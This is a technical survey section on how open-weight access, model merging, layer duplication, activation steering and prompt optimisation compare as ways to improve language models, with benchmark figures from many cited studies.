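Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in AI agent, used open weights to build a model specialised for that agent. It released the model, Composer 2, in March 2026. The base model was Kimi K2.5, whose weights Moonshot AI had published, but Cursor didn't mention this in its launch post. A developer found a reference to Kimi in Cursor's API, and a co-founder then acknowledged the omission, according to Particle.news' *Cursor Confirms Composer 2 Built on Moonshot’s Kimi K2.5 After Community Discovery*.

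The Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes two phases of training. The first continued the base model's pretraining to improve its knowledge of code, and the second was large-scale reinforcement learning on software tasks. Rush, in *A technical report on Composer 2*, writes that Cursor tried to imitate its real product closely in the second phase, so the model practised with the tools it would later use. He also reports that lowering the loss in the first phase led to better results after the second, which fits the general rule that reinforcement learning depends on a strong starting point.

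Cursor followed the same recipe, with the same Kimi weights, for Composer 2.5 in May 2026. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that the model came third on Artificial Analysis' index of coding agents and first on one of its harder software benchmarks. These are outside measurements, unlike the scores on CursorBench, which Cursor designed. The standard version costs $0.50 per million input tokens and $2.50 per million output tokens, a twentieth of GPT-6 Astra's price. The rankings don't show how much of the model's performance came from reinforcement learning and how much from Kimi or the extra pretraining.

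Lee Robinson, a vice president at Cursor, said that about a quarter of the compute in Composer 2 came from the Kimi base and the rest from Cursor's own training. For Composer 2.5, Handy AI's newsletter *Model Drop* (2026) puts Cursor's share at 85%. If both figures count compute in the same way, Cursor used about three times as much compute as Moonshot had for the first model and nearly six times as much for the second. These are rough figures from the company and the press, but if they are anywhere near right, Composer is closer to a new model than to an enhancement that takes little compute.

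Cursor did at least some of this work on another company's machines. Willison (2026) quotes a statement from Moonshot that Cursor used Kimi K2.5 through a hosted reinforcement-learning platform run by Fireworks AI, under a commercial agreement. Because the weights were open, Cursor could choose a host that would train the model on Cursor's terms for as long as Cursor was willing to pay. No closed provider's public service offers training at this scale, and a pause at $5,000 or a limit of 50,000 prompts suits much smaller projects.

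### Which services remain in December 2026

OpenAI's public service no longer has a model that customers can train with reinforcement fine-tuning. The only one was o4-mini, which, according to OpenAI, was due to shut down on 23 October 2026 along with all the versions customers had tuned. OpenAI set a later closing date for new fine-tuning jobs, but reinforcement fine-tuning can't continue until then without a model to train. The original GPT-5 is also leaving OpenAI's API.

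Microsoft's customers have more time. In late May 2026, Microsoft moved GPT-5 training from private preview to "gated GA", a finished product that customers still need an invitation to use. Microsoft also schedules the retirement of tuned models separately from that of the originals. The table shows the position in December 2026, based on the latest information for each service.

| Service | Models | Position in December 2026 | As of |
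|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | o4-mini | Closed; tuned versions shut down too | August 2026 |
| Microsoft Foundry | o4-mini | Existing customers can train until at least 16 April 2027 and use tuned models until 16 October 2027 | June 2026 |
| Microsoft Foundry | GPT-5 | Invited customers only; the original model retires on 6 February 2027 | June 2026 |
| Amazon Bedrock | Nova 2 Lite, gpt-oss-20B, Qwen3 32B | Probably still open | August 2026 |
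| Tinker | Open models, including Inkling | Probably still open | July 2026 |

Amazon also trains open models through SageMaker, its platform for machine-learning developers. AWS's *Amazon SageMaker AI now supports serverless reinforcement fine-tuning for 12 additional models* (2026) lists gpt-oss-120b among the models added in March.

In December 2026, the only closed OpenAI models still available for reinforcement learning are o4-mini and GPT-5. Both are offered through Microsoft, and new customers need an invitation for either. Most customers who want reinforcement learning therefore have to choose between Amazon's Nova 2 Lite and an open model.

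## Merging models and rearranging layers

Someone who has the weights of several models can also combine the abilities that other people have trained into them. Model merging calculates one new set of weights from two or more existing sets. For example, a developer might merge a version of a model tuned for maths with another tuned for Japanese, to try to get a single model that handles both. The software calculates each new weight from the corresponding weights in the two originals. Merging needs no training data or gradients, and the merged model takes no more compute to run than one of the originals.

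The merging calculation uses every weight of every model involved, so text and log-probabilities aren't enough. A user with a copy of an open model can't merge it with Claude, because Anthropic doesn't release Claude's weights.

### Adding up the changes

Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, subtracted a model's original weights from its fine-tuned weights and called the difference a task vector. To merge two fine-tuned models, A and B, the software scales both differences and adds them to the base model they came from:

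θ_merged = θ_base + λ(θ_A − θ_base) + λ(θ_B − θ_base)

If a weight is 1.0 in the base model, 1.4 in A and 0.9 in B, the differences from the base are 0.4 and −0.1. Multiplying both by λ = 0.5 gives a merged weight of 1.0 + 0.2 − 0.05, or 1.15. The user normally chooses λ by testing several values on held-out questions.

With image classifiers, merging two models this way kept 98.9% of the specialists' accuracy on average, and merging eight kept 91.2%. Ilharco and colleagues used subtraction to make GPT-2 Large less toxic. They fine-tuned it on toxic comments, then subtracted the resulting task vector from the original model, which cut the share of toxic outputs from 4.8% to 0.8%.

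In the example above, 1.15 is also the plain average of 1.4 and 0.9. Researchers call such an average a model soup, usually when it combines several versions of one model trained for the same task with different settings. To make a greedy soup, they add one version at a time and keep it only if the averaged model performs better.

### When changes conflict

Averaging can erase something useful. If A needs the change of 0.4 for maths, and B's change of −0.1 is an accident of training, the merged model loses most of the useful change for no benefit. Yadav, Tam and colleagues (2023), in *TIES-Merging*, deal with such interference in three steps:

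1. The software sets the smallest changes in each model to zero, typically keeping only the largest 20%.
2. For each weight, it adds up the remaining changes and takes the sign of the total. If both changes in the example survive the first step, the total is 0.3, so the sign is positive.
3. It averages only the changes with that sign. This leaves A's 0.4, so with λ = 1 the merged weight is 1.4.

DARE, a method from 2024, sets a random fraction p of each model's changes to zero and divides the rest by 1 − p. If p is 0.9, the surviving changes become ten times as large, which keeps the expected change to each weight the same. With two models, only about 1% of the weights then keep changes from both, so the models seldom conflict. DARE can also be used before TIES.

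*Evolutionary Optimization of Model Merging Recipes* (Akiba, Shing and colleagues, 2024) uses an evolutionary algorithm to find the merge settings instead of choosing them by hand. The algorithm builds merged models from many recipes, tests them, and varies the best recipes to make new ones. Besides mixing weights, a recipe can change the path through the layers, for example by sending the output of a layer in one model to a layer in another. The merged models inherited the weaknesses of their source models, and some of their answers were incoherent.

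### Which models can merge

Simple weight arithmetic requires models with the same architecture, so that each weight in one has a counterpart in the other. The models usually also need to come from the same base model. Swapping two neurons in a feed-forward layer, along with their connections, doesn't change what the network computes. Separately trained models may therefore learn the same function in different positions, in which case averaging their weights mixes unrelated functions. In models fine-tuned from the same base, functions mostly stay in their original positions. Some methods align the neurons of unrelated models before merging, but this adds a step that can go wrong.

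Proxy-tuning, which adds differences in logits, works between models of different sizes. Merging can't, because it adds differences in weights.

*What Matters for Model Merging at Scale?* (Yadav, Vu and colleagues, 2024) reports 384 merging experiments on Google's PaLM 2, with sizes from 1 to 64 billion parameters and up to eight specialists at a time. Larger models were easier to merge, and so were specialists that started from an instruction-tuned model. At the largest sizes, the choice of merging method made little difference. A merge of eight large specialists often did better on unfamiliar tasks than a model trained on all eight tasks together. PaLM 2's weights were never public, but several of the researchers worked at Google. A closed provider can therefore merge its own models, even though its customers can't.

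The specialists in that study each had a distinct task, whereas public fine-tuned models often overlap or conflict, and merging them has produced much smaller gains. In *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models*, Hitit, Girrbach and Akata (2025) downloaded twelve fine-tuned versions of each of four Llama and Qwen models with 3 to 8 billion parameters and tested merges on 16 benchmarks. Merging all twelve with task arithmetic raised average accuracy by about 1 point over the base model. TIES raised it by 0.1 points, and two other, more elaborate methods lowered it by 2.4 and 5.4 points.

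Even the 1-point gain is notable, since only a quarter of the fine-tuned versions beat their own base model on these general tests. But for Llama 3.1 8B, the best single version scored 0.6 points higher than the merge of all twelve, so a user would have done better to use that version unmerged.

### Moving reasoning between models

If reinforcement learning improves a model's reasoning by changing its weights, a user might be able to add the same change to another model and skip the training. Zbeeb, Hammoud and Ghanem (2025), in *Reasoning Vectors*, tried this with public versions of Qwen2.5. They took the weights of a model trained with GRPO on school maths problems and subtracted those of a model given only supervised fine-tuning on the same problems. They then added the difference to Qwen's standard instruction-tuned model.

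The 7-billion-parameter model's score rose from 55.3% to 58.9% on GSM8K and from 76.8% to 79.3% on the coding test HumanEval. Its score on a set of science questions fell by 1.5 points. Subtracting the difference from the 1.5-billion-parameter model lowered its GSM8K score from 45.1% to 33.4%, so the difference affects maths ability.

The evidence for a gain is weaker than it looks. Every score comes from a single run, and 2.5 points on HumanEval is about four problems. The paper's headline gain of 5 points on GSM8K also includes the effect of adding "Think step by step" to the prompt, and the researchers didn't report the original model's score with that prompt. The starting scores are low for these models, so part of the gain may come from answering in the expected format.

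This kind of transfer is most attractive when the target model has something the donor lacks. *Enhancing Japanese Large Language Models with Reasoning Vectors* (2025) adds the weight changes from reasoning training to Japanese models, so that their developers don't have to repeat that training in Japanese. It builds on an earlier method called the chat vector, in which a developer can train a base model further on Chinese text, then add the difference in weights between the original base model and its chat version. The Chinese model then follows instructions without any instruction data of its own. Transfer gets riskier as the target moves further from the common ancestor. *Leveraging Parameter Space Symmetries for Reasoning Skill Transfer in LLMs* (2025) warns that conflicting changes can lower performance when the two models' weights have diverged a lot.

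Merging can also shorten a model's reasoning. In long-to-short merging, the developer combines a model that reasons at length with a related model that answers briefly, such as a Qwen maths model and a DeepSeek-R1 student trained from it. The simplest version is a weighted average:

θ_merged = αθ_long + (1 − α)θ_short

In tests with Qwen models of 7 billion parameters, *Activation-Guided Consensus Merging for Large Language Models* (2025) found that plain averaging made responses 34.6% shorter and TIES made them 53.0% shorter. *Don't Overthink It* (2025), a survey, cites reductions of up to 55% without loss of answer quality. According to another survey, *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025), it is hard to use merging to give long reasoning to models with about 1.5 billion parameters, or to shorten the reasoning of models with 14 or 32 billion without losing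 accuracy.

Recent methods, such as *Low-Rank Hierarchical Merging for Efficient Long-to-Short Reasoning* (2026), give each layer its own coefficient instead of using one α for the whole model. *Ada-R1* (2025) trains the merged model further to match the length of its reasoning to the problem. An API customer who only wants shorter reasoning may not need merging, because they can often lower the reasoning effort setting instead.

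### Merging or training together

A developer who has the data for every task can train one model on all of them at once, which scored higher than merging in the TIES experiments. With T5-Large, an older language model, joint training averaged 88.1%, compared with 76.9% for TIES and 59.6% for plain averaging of the specialists.

The gap is much smaller in recent work on reinforcement learning. *To Mix or To Merge* (2026) compares the two approaches with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. The researchers trained five specialists, in maths, coding, science, instruction following and tool use, and then combined them in several ways. They also trained one model on all five areas together. The scores are averages over nine tests, and the GPU hours cover the reinforcement learning and any distillation.

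| Method | Average score | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average of the five specialists' weights | 53.7 | 15,779 |
| TIES merge of the five specialists | 61.0 | 15,779 |
| Joint reinforcement learning | 61.2 | 10,051 |
| On-policy distillation from the five specialists | 61.6 | 17,230 |

TIES almost matched joint training, but training the five specialists took over 50% more computing. When both approaches used the same total number of training steps, joint training scored 4.15 points higher. Merging also affected the skills unevenly. The TIES merge scored 81.2% on AIME 2024, above the maths specialist's 77.7%, but 60.8% on a coding test, below the coding specialist's 65.0%.

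Other developers have found joint training harder. *From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (2026) describes a company's own model, which had to follow instructions, call functions and handle general requests. Training on several rewards at once made the model worse at following strict instructions, so the team trained three specialist models separately and merged them. Whether joint training works probably depends on how compatible the rewards are.

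Joint training can also be impractical for agents, because every task's environment and grader must run at the same time. Merging avoids this, but *Behavior Knowledge Merge in Reinforced Agentic Models* (2026) reports that standard merging makes agents trained by reinforcement learning perform worse. Such training often changes only some of the weights, and different ones in each agent. If training changed a weight by 0.4 in one agent and left it unchanged in another, averaging the two cuts the change to 0.2. The paper's method averages only the changes that agents share and keeps the rest at full strength or slightly above.

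*When Model Merging Rivals Joint Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (McClendon, 2026) found no clear difference between merging and joint training. McClendon trained two adapters for Qwen3-8B on easy and medium tasks from AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate simulated apps. Each adapter alone, the merged models and the jointly trained model all solved between 12% and 16% of 168 test tasks, up from 6.6% for the base model. With so few tasks, the test could easily have missed a difference of several points. The two adapters had changed the weights in nearly unrelated directions, which may be why the TIES merging method did no better than a simpler merge would have.

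The best time to stop training a specialist model depends on how the developer plans to merge it. Kozodoi, Afolabi and Butler (2026), in *Are we Merging the Right Models?*, saved versions of their specialists at between 25% and 500% of the training that gave the lowest validation loss. Averaging worked much worse with overtrained specialists, while methods that drop some of the changes made in training worked best with specialists trained well past the point of lowest validation loss. Finding the best combination takes many saved versions, and OpenAI's fine-tuning service keeps only three.

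### Copying layers to make a deeper model

A developer who has the weights can also rearrange the model's layers. In depth up-scaling, the developer copies some of the layers, inserts the copies to make a deeper model, and then trains the result further. The standard example is SOLAR, a 2023 model. *LESA* (2025) describes how SOLAR's developers took a 32-layer model and put its first 24 layers in front of its last 24. The new model had 48 layers and included layers 9 to 24 of the original twice.

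This doesn't wreck the model because each layer only adds its result to the residual stream, so a repeated layer still receives input in roughly the form it was trained to process. The main weakness is the join, where the output of layer 24 goes into layer 9. *JAI-1* (2025), a report on a Thai language model, attributes the often poor performance of SOLAR's method without further training to this join. The JAI-1 team instead duplicated the layers block by block, which was more flexible but disrupted the original order even more. To imitate that order, the team added skip connections between identical blocks, which let data bypass part of the network. The team reports that these connections made training more stable.

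Copying layers doesn't seem to add ability by itself. *Mi:dm 2.0 Korea-centric Bilingual Language Models* (2026) extended an 8-billion-parameter model to 48 layers by duplicating layers that changed their input relatively little. Before any new training, the larger model performed about as well as the original. The copies gave it room to learn more during continued pretraining, which used carefully cleaned data.

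Going from 32 to 48 layers also permanently increases the computing needed for each token by about 50%. With a long second round of pretraining, depth up-scaling is closer to a cheap way to build a new model than to a capability enhancement. A closed provider could do all this for a customer but would have to host a separate large model for them.

### Merging on a provider's servers

Merging adapters would be much easier to offer. If a customer has trained two adapters on the same hosted model, the provider could combine them in each weight matrix:

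W′ = W + λ₁B₁A₁ + λ₂B₂A₂

The sum of two rank-16 adapters has rank at most 32, and the provider could serve it like any other adapter. The provider would have to add the products B₁A₁ and B₂A₂, because averaging the B matrices and the A matrices separately would introduce the mixed terms B₁A₂ and B₂A₁, which neither training run produced.

The customer would only need to choose λ₁ and λ₂. LoraHub, a method Hitit and colleagues mention, finds such coefficients without gradients by testing merged adapters on sample questions. A customer could run the same search through an API by sending coefficients and grading the replies. Merging therefore needs the weights, but the customer doesn't need to hold them. It is unclear whether any closed provider offers this. Tinker's customers can download their adapters and merge them themselves.

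A user with only text access can combine models' answers instead of their weights. The models can come from different companies, as they do in Land's system. With voting, the user pays for an answer from every model. Routing is cheaper because the software picks one model for each question. For example, it might send billing complaints to one tuned model and delivery complaints to another.

Routing also preserves each specialist's accuracy on its own task. In the T5-Large experiments, the separate specialists averaged 88.8% on their own tasks, so a router that always picked the right one would have beaten the TIES merge by 12 points and joint training by a small margin. Merging works better when memory is limited, because only one model has to be loaded, or when a single answer needs both skills, such as explaining a maths problem in Japanese.

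## Reading and editing activations

Merging and fine-tuning change a model's weights, but a user who can access the activations can change what the model computes while it answers without altering the weights. The usual method is activation steering, which adds a fixed list of numbers, called a steering vector, to the activations at some layer.

### Making a steering vector

Suppose a user wants a model to check its results more often when it solves maths problems. The simplest recipe has five steps:

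1. The user collects two sets of texts that differ mainly in this respect, say 100 solutions with checks and 100 without.
2. They run both sets through the model and record the activations at one layer. This requires an interface that lets them read activations.
3. They average the activations of each set and subtract one average from the other. Any computer can do this.
4. While the model answers a new question, the software adds a multiple of the difference to the activations at that layer. This requires writing to the activations at every token.
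5. The user tries several multiples on practice questions and keeps the best one.

In symbols, the vector and the edit are

v = mean(h₊) − mean(h₋)

h′ = h + a·v

where h₊ and h₋ are the activations from the two sets and a sets the strength. In a toy model with three activations, the averages might be (2.0, 0.5, 1.0) with checks and (1.0, 0.5, 1.5) without, so v is (1.0, 0, −0.5). If a new token has activations of (0.4, 1.2, 0.3) and a is 2, the edit changes them to (2.4, 1.2, −0.7).

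Averaging removes most of the variation within each set and keeps the differences between the two sets, including accidental ones. If the solutions with checks are longer, for example, v will also push the model towards longer answers.

A steering vector passes through the remaining layers, so its effect depends on the context, whereas a logit bias favours the same tokens everywhere. The user can also keep the weights frozen and use gradient descent to find the v that makes good answers most likely. This requires the interface to supply gradients as well.

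### Steering towards true answers

Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, steered Meta's LLaMA-7B on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. They trained a small classifier on the output of each attention head (one of the parallel units within an attention layer) to judge whether an answer was true. The best classifier was right 83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The activations therefore contained information about truth that the model's answers often didn't reflect.

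Li and colleagues then shifted the outputs of selected heads along the mean difference between true and false answers. They compared this with other ways of using the same 5% of the questions. Scores are percentages:

| Method | Answers both true and informative | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B alone | 30.5 | 25.7 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 36.1 | 24.2 |
| Steering | 43.5 | 25.9 |
| Worked examples in the prompt | 49.5 | 32.5 |
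| Worked examples and steering | 51.4 | 32.5 |

Worked examples, which need only text access, beat steering. Steering also hardly changed the multiple-choice score, so much of its gain may come from how the model answered rather than from knowing better which answer was true. Stronger steering made the model reply "I have no comment" more often, which counts as true but not informative.

Tests that Li and colleagues hadn't used to build the vectors are better evidence of a gain in capability. The steered model's score rose from 35.7% to 40.2% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, and from 89.6% to 91.1% on a multiple-choice version of TriviaQA. Li and colleagues think the MMLU score rose partly because MMLU is similar to TruthfulQA. LLaMA-7B was a weak model even in 2023, so we can't infer much from these results about what steering would add to a current model.

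### How much reasoning can steering bring out?

Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, used steering to study what a base model gains when a developer trains it to reason. They sorted the sentences in reasoning traces into 5 to 15 categories per model, such as checking an intermediate result, and trained a steering vector in the base model for each category. Their hybrid system then writes each token as follows:

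1. The base model and the reasoning model read the same text and predict the next token. If they agree, the software writes that token.
2. If they disagree, the software reads the reasoning model's activations to decide which category of reasoning fits.
3. It adds the vector for that category to the base model's activations, at a strength that a small network predicts.
4. The base model writes the token.

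The results depended heavily on how the developer had trained the reasoning model. These are the scores on MATH500, in percent, with the share of the gap between the base and reasoning models that the hybrid closed:

| Base model, and training of the reasoning model | Base | Hybrid | Reasoning model | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, reinforcement learning | 39.1 | 55.2 | 58.6 | 83% |
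| Qwen2.5-7B, reinforcement learning | 63.9 | 75.7 | 87.6 | 50% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, reinforcement learning | 61.1 | 81.8 | 95.8 | 60% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, distillation | 32.3 | 33.1 | 94.0 | 1% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, distillation | 61.0 | 66.4 | 97.5 | 15% |

The hybrids closed about 76% of the gap, averaged over three maths tests, for the four models trained with reinforcement learning. Venhoff and colleagues report 11% for distilled models, but the four purely distilled models average 8.5%, so the 11% seems to include QwQ-32B, which had both kinds of training.

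For the reinforcement-learning models, the software steered only about 5 to 12% of the tokens. The choice of vector also mattered. In tests with two of these models, the full system closed about 77% of the gap, while steering with a randomly chosen category closed 20 to 28% and steering in random directions made the base model worse.

Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use kinds of reasoning it already has, whereas distillation adds new ones. The first claim agrees with the theory behind power sampling, that reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to write good solutions it could already write. The claim about distillation is less secure because, as Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge, they may have failed to find good vectors for the distilled models.

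The hybrid has to run the reasoning model at every token, so a user would do better to use that model's answers directly. The 76% figure applies only to maths, with answers of at most 2,048 tokens.

A fixed vector needs no second model, but the gains are much smaller. In *RealControlBench*, Cai, Hu and colleagues (2026) made vectors by comparing GPT-5.1's correct solutions to 160 maths problems with a smaller model's own attempts. They tested three models with 8 or 9 billion parameters on 280 other problems from MATH500. The best steering method for each model added between 0.7 and 3.2 percentage points, or two to nine problems. On Llama 3.1 8B, a prompt did slightly better than any of the vectors. The gains didn't carry over reliably to other contests. For example, the best method for Llama on MATH500 lowered its AIME 2024 score from two problems to one.

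Training the vectors may work better. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) reports that middle-layer vectors trained for maths reasoning on Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Llama 3.1 8B often give strong improvements. *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (2025) describes training such vectors by reinforcement learning, with a reward for each correct answer. A vector of 4,096 numbers for each of 32 layers would have 131,072 trainable numbers in total, as many as a rank-16 adapter for a single 4,096 × 4,096 matrix. Steering of this kind is a very small form of fine-tuning and, like an adapter, needs gradients.

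### Steering compared with prompting

Most steering research aims to change style or behaviour, where a prompt is the obvious alternative. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared steering with prompting on 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. Each method had to make Google's Gemma 2 models bring the concept into their answers to unrelated instructions. The researchers generated training examples for each concept with GPT-4o mini, chose the steering strength on five instructions and tested on five others. A language model then scored each answer from 0 to 2 separately on use of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency.

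The final score is the harmonic mean of the three. An answer with 2, 1 and 2 points gets 1.5, but an answer with 2, 2 and 0 gets nothing, so a model can't score well by repeating "Golden Gate Bridge" and ignoring the question. These are the average scores for steering at layer 20, with prompting and LoRA for comparison:

| Method | Access it needs | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Text | 0.731 | 1.075 |
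| LoRA adapter | Gradients and weight updates | 0.641 | 0.602 |
| ReFT-r1, a trained vector | Activations and gradients | 0.509 | 0.630 |
| Mean difference | Activations | 0.178 | 0.322 |
| Feature from a sparse autoencoder | Activations | 0.151 | 0.191 |

A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that breaks activations down into many features, which researchers label and can use as steering vectors. Larger steering strengths made answers less relevant for every method. The mean difference was among the best methods for detecting a concept in a text, slightly ahead of asking a language model, but it was far worse at steering towards the concept. Reading activations can therefore be useful even where editing them works badly.

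In reply, *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) nearly tripled the sparse autoencoders' scores by picking features according to their effect on the output. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) also changed how features were chosen and labelled, and came close to LoRA's score, which was still well below prompting's. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) criticises the benchmark itself for using many very narrow concepts and test instructions that weren't written to suit them.

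A later method overtook prompting. In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) found that a prompt changes a model's activations strongly at some tokens and barely at others, whereas ordinary steering adds the same amount at every token. They therefore trained vectors at every layer, with a strength that depends on the token, to imitate the changes a successful prompt makes. This method scored 0.871 on the smaller Gemma model and 1.120 on the larger one. Its lead over prompting on the larger model is small, and the smaller model's answers became noticeably less relevant.

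Prompting still works much better than steering on some simple tasks. Cai and colleagues tested five formatting rules, such as writing in lower case or in a single sentence. With the rule in the prompt, the three models followed it 90 to 96% of the time on average. With the best steering method and no written rule, they followed it 28 to 39% of the time, and no steering method ever got a model to end its answer with "Hope this helps!"

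### What steering adds to a prompt

Users can combine prompting with steering. Heyman and Vandeputte gave four models formatting instructions in the prompt and also steered them towards following those instructions. With one of their methods, the share of instructions followed rose from 72.5% to 89.8% for Phi-3-mini and from 85.7% to 93.1% for Gemma 2 9B. Some models' answers became less coherent. Following instructions more reliably may be useful when another program has to read the output, but it doesn't make the models better at solving problems.

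Steering can also put a model into internal states that prompts apparently can't produce. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (2026) describes a search for prompts whose activations match those of a steered model, and presents evidence that no such prompts exist. This evidence isn't proof for any given model, because nobody can check every possible prompt. An unusual internal state also doesn't necessarily mean a better answer, since different activations can lead to the same text.

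Steering strength is also easier to adjust than a prompt. A user can raise the strength *a* from 1.0 to 1.1, but it's hard to make an instruction 10% stronger. The vector takes up no space in the prompt, though this saves little when the prompt is short. Prompts in one rerun of AxBench averaged 93 tokens, according to *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026).

### Remote access to internals

Steering requires two types of access in Bucknall and Trager's taxonomy, inspecting and modifying. A provider could offer both through a hosted service without giving users a copy of the weights.

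Researchers can already read and edit the activations of open models through a hosted service. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2025) describes a Python library, NNsight, and a hosting service, the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), which the US National Science Foundation supports. A researcher writes a short program that names a layer, the change to make there and the values to save. NNsight sends these instructions to NDIF, which runs them on an already loaded model shared by several users. The paper's project page lists activations, gradients and parameters among the things users can access.

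Sending the program to the machine that runs the model avoids transferring large amounts of data. At two bytes per number, the activations between the layers of a 32-layer model with a width of 4,096 take up about 262 MB for 1,000 tokens, while a steering vector for one layer takes up only about 8 KB.

The hosted models include Llama 3.1 405B, according to NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI*. At two bytes per weight, that model needs about 810 GB of memory, far more than most researchers have. Registering for an API key is free. NDIF calls NNsight a structured access API because it lets people customise a model "without taking custody of the weights".

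The company Goodfire sold similar access through Ember, an API for finding and adjusting features in open models such as Llama 3.3 70B. Goodfire's *Our approach to safety* says the company removed features associated with harmful content and monitored inputs and outputs. Goodfire had deprecated the API by February 2026, according to a note on *Feature Steering for Reliable and Expressive AI Engineering*. API Evangelist's directory entry *Goodfire* says the company is moving this work into a platform called Silico, but it is unclear whether Silico gives customers the same hosted access.

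### Why closed models don't offer it

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google offered customers no access to activations in August 2023, and none of them appears to have added it since. One likely reason is that activations reveal a lot about the weights. Carlini and colleagues recovered a model's last layer from its logits, except for an unknown linear transformation. A customer who could also read the vectors entering that layer could solve for its whole weight matrix from d independent examples, where d is the model's width. They could then try to reconstruct the layers below in a similar way, though those are harder because they aren't linear.

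Activations could also expose hidden reasoning. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* notes that different prompts almost certainly produce different activations. A customer could therefore in principle recover the text from the activations, including the reasoning that providers now encrypt.

Letting customers edit activations without reading them would reveal less about the model. But edits can weaken a model's safeguards, so the provider would have to test them, as OpenAI tests fine-tuned models. Applying different edits for different customers would also complicate serving, because servers usually process many requests together. Few customers are likely to ask for activation editing while prompts can achieve most of the same results.

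A provider could avoid showing any activations by computing and applying the vector on its own servers. The customer would upload two sets of examples and choose the strength. Someone who holds the weights can also make the edit permanent. Li and colleagues point out that a constant shift can become part of the model's bias terms, which are fixed numbers that a layer adds to its output. They published a version of Llama 2 7B edited this way, which anyone can run without steering software.

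## How far less access can reproduce the same gain

In AxBench, prompting beat both trained adapters and most forms of steering, although prompting needs the least access. A user with only text access might therefore get much of the gain that others get from training. A fair test would give both approaches the same model, tasks and budget, but few studies do this. In *EvoTest* (2025), for example, an agent that improved between text games without training beat the methods that update weights, but those methods used a different base model.

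### Rewriting the prompt instead of the weights

*GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan et al., 2025) reports one of the closest comparisons. The researchers improved the open model Qwen3 8B on six tasks, once by reinforcement learning with GRPO and once by changing only its prompts.

GEPA is a program that rewrites prompts by trial and error. One of its tasks was HotpotQA, where a question needs facts from several documents and the model has to write a second search query after reading the results of the first. The loop works like this:

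1. GEPA starts with a one-line prompt that only tells the model to produce a query.
2. It runs the prompt on a few training questions and records the model's reasoning, its searches and the results.
3. A language model reads this record, the scores and any written feedback, such as a compiler's error message, and rewrites the prompt.
4. GEPA tests the new prompt on the same few questions. If the score improves, it keeps the prompt and scores it on a separate validation set.
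5. It picks a prompt from those it has kept and repeats the process until the budget runs out. The prompt with the best average on the validation set wins.

In step 5, GEPA sometimes picks a prompt that doesn't have the best average. Suppose prompt A solves the first two of three validation questions and prompt B solves only the third. B has the lower average, but it may contain a trick that A lacks, so GEPA keeps both and picks A more often. Across four of the tasks, this rule gave an average gain of 12.4 points, compared with 6.1 for always rewriting the prompt with the best average.

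One of the final prompts for HotpotQA told the model to look for whatever the first search had missed. For example, if the first result gave the population of a small parish but the question was about the whole region, the model should search for the region.

GRPO had 24,000 attempts at every task. The scores are percentages:

| Task | Before | GRPO | GEPA | GEPA's attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
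| HotpotQA (combining documents) | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 | 6,871 |
| HoVer (checking claims) | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 | 7,051 |
| PUPA (protecting private details) | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 | 2,426 |
| IFBench (following instructions) | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 | 3,593 |
| LiveBench-Math | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 | 1,839 |
| AIME 2025 (competition maths) | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 | 1,839 |

GEPA beat GRPO on five of the six tasks and scored about 6 points higher on average. Agrawal and colleagues also report that it needed up to 35 times fewer attempts. That figure comes from IFBench, where GEPA found its final prompt after 678 attempts. A user wouldn't know at that point that no better prompt would follow, so the total of 3,593 attempts is the more realistic count. That is still about a seventh of the number GRPO used.

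The largest gains came on tasks where a one-line prompt left out information the model needed. GEPA also had more to learn from, because it received written feedback while GRPO received only a score. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) therefore recommends separating how efficiently a method searches from what it can achieve. More detailed feedback could speed up the search even if changing the prompt and changing the weights could produce the same behaviour. The paper also cites a 2026 study of a simpler prompt optimiser, in which GRPO did better on some tasks.

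The GRPO run was also small, since DeepSeek's R1-Zero trained on over 200 times as many answers. GRPO scored higher on AIME, where better instructions are less likely to help, so a longer run might have widened that lead.

Later tests of GEPA also found gains, but they were smaller or less general. *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026) used it with a DeepSeek model on 250 maths problems and raised exact matches from 85.2% to 90.8%, a gain of 14 problems. A hand-written prompt gained 2 points, which was not statistically significant. Some of GEPA's gain came from rules about the answer format, such as giving exact values instead of decimals. The result also comes from only one optimisation run.

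It is less clear whether an optimised prompt also works with other models. Prompts that Agrawal and colleagues optimised with Qwen3 8B raised GPT-4.1 mini's average by 9.0 points, compared with 12.2 for prompts optimised with GPT-4.1 mini itself. If that held generally, a user could develop prompts on a cheap open model and use them with a closed one, which is impossible with an adapter. But in *Beyond the Answer* (2026), prompts that GEPA had optimised on DeepSeek-V3.2 did worse on Claude Sonnet 4.6 than hand-written prompts asking for step-by-step reasoning. The scores suggest that each test had only 36 questions, so small differences are weak evidence.

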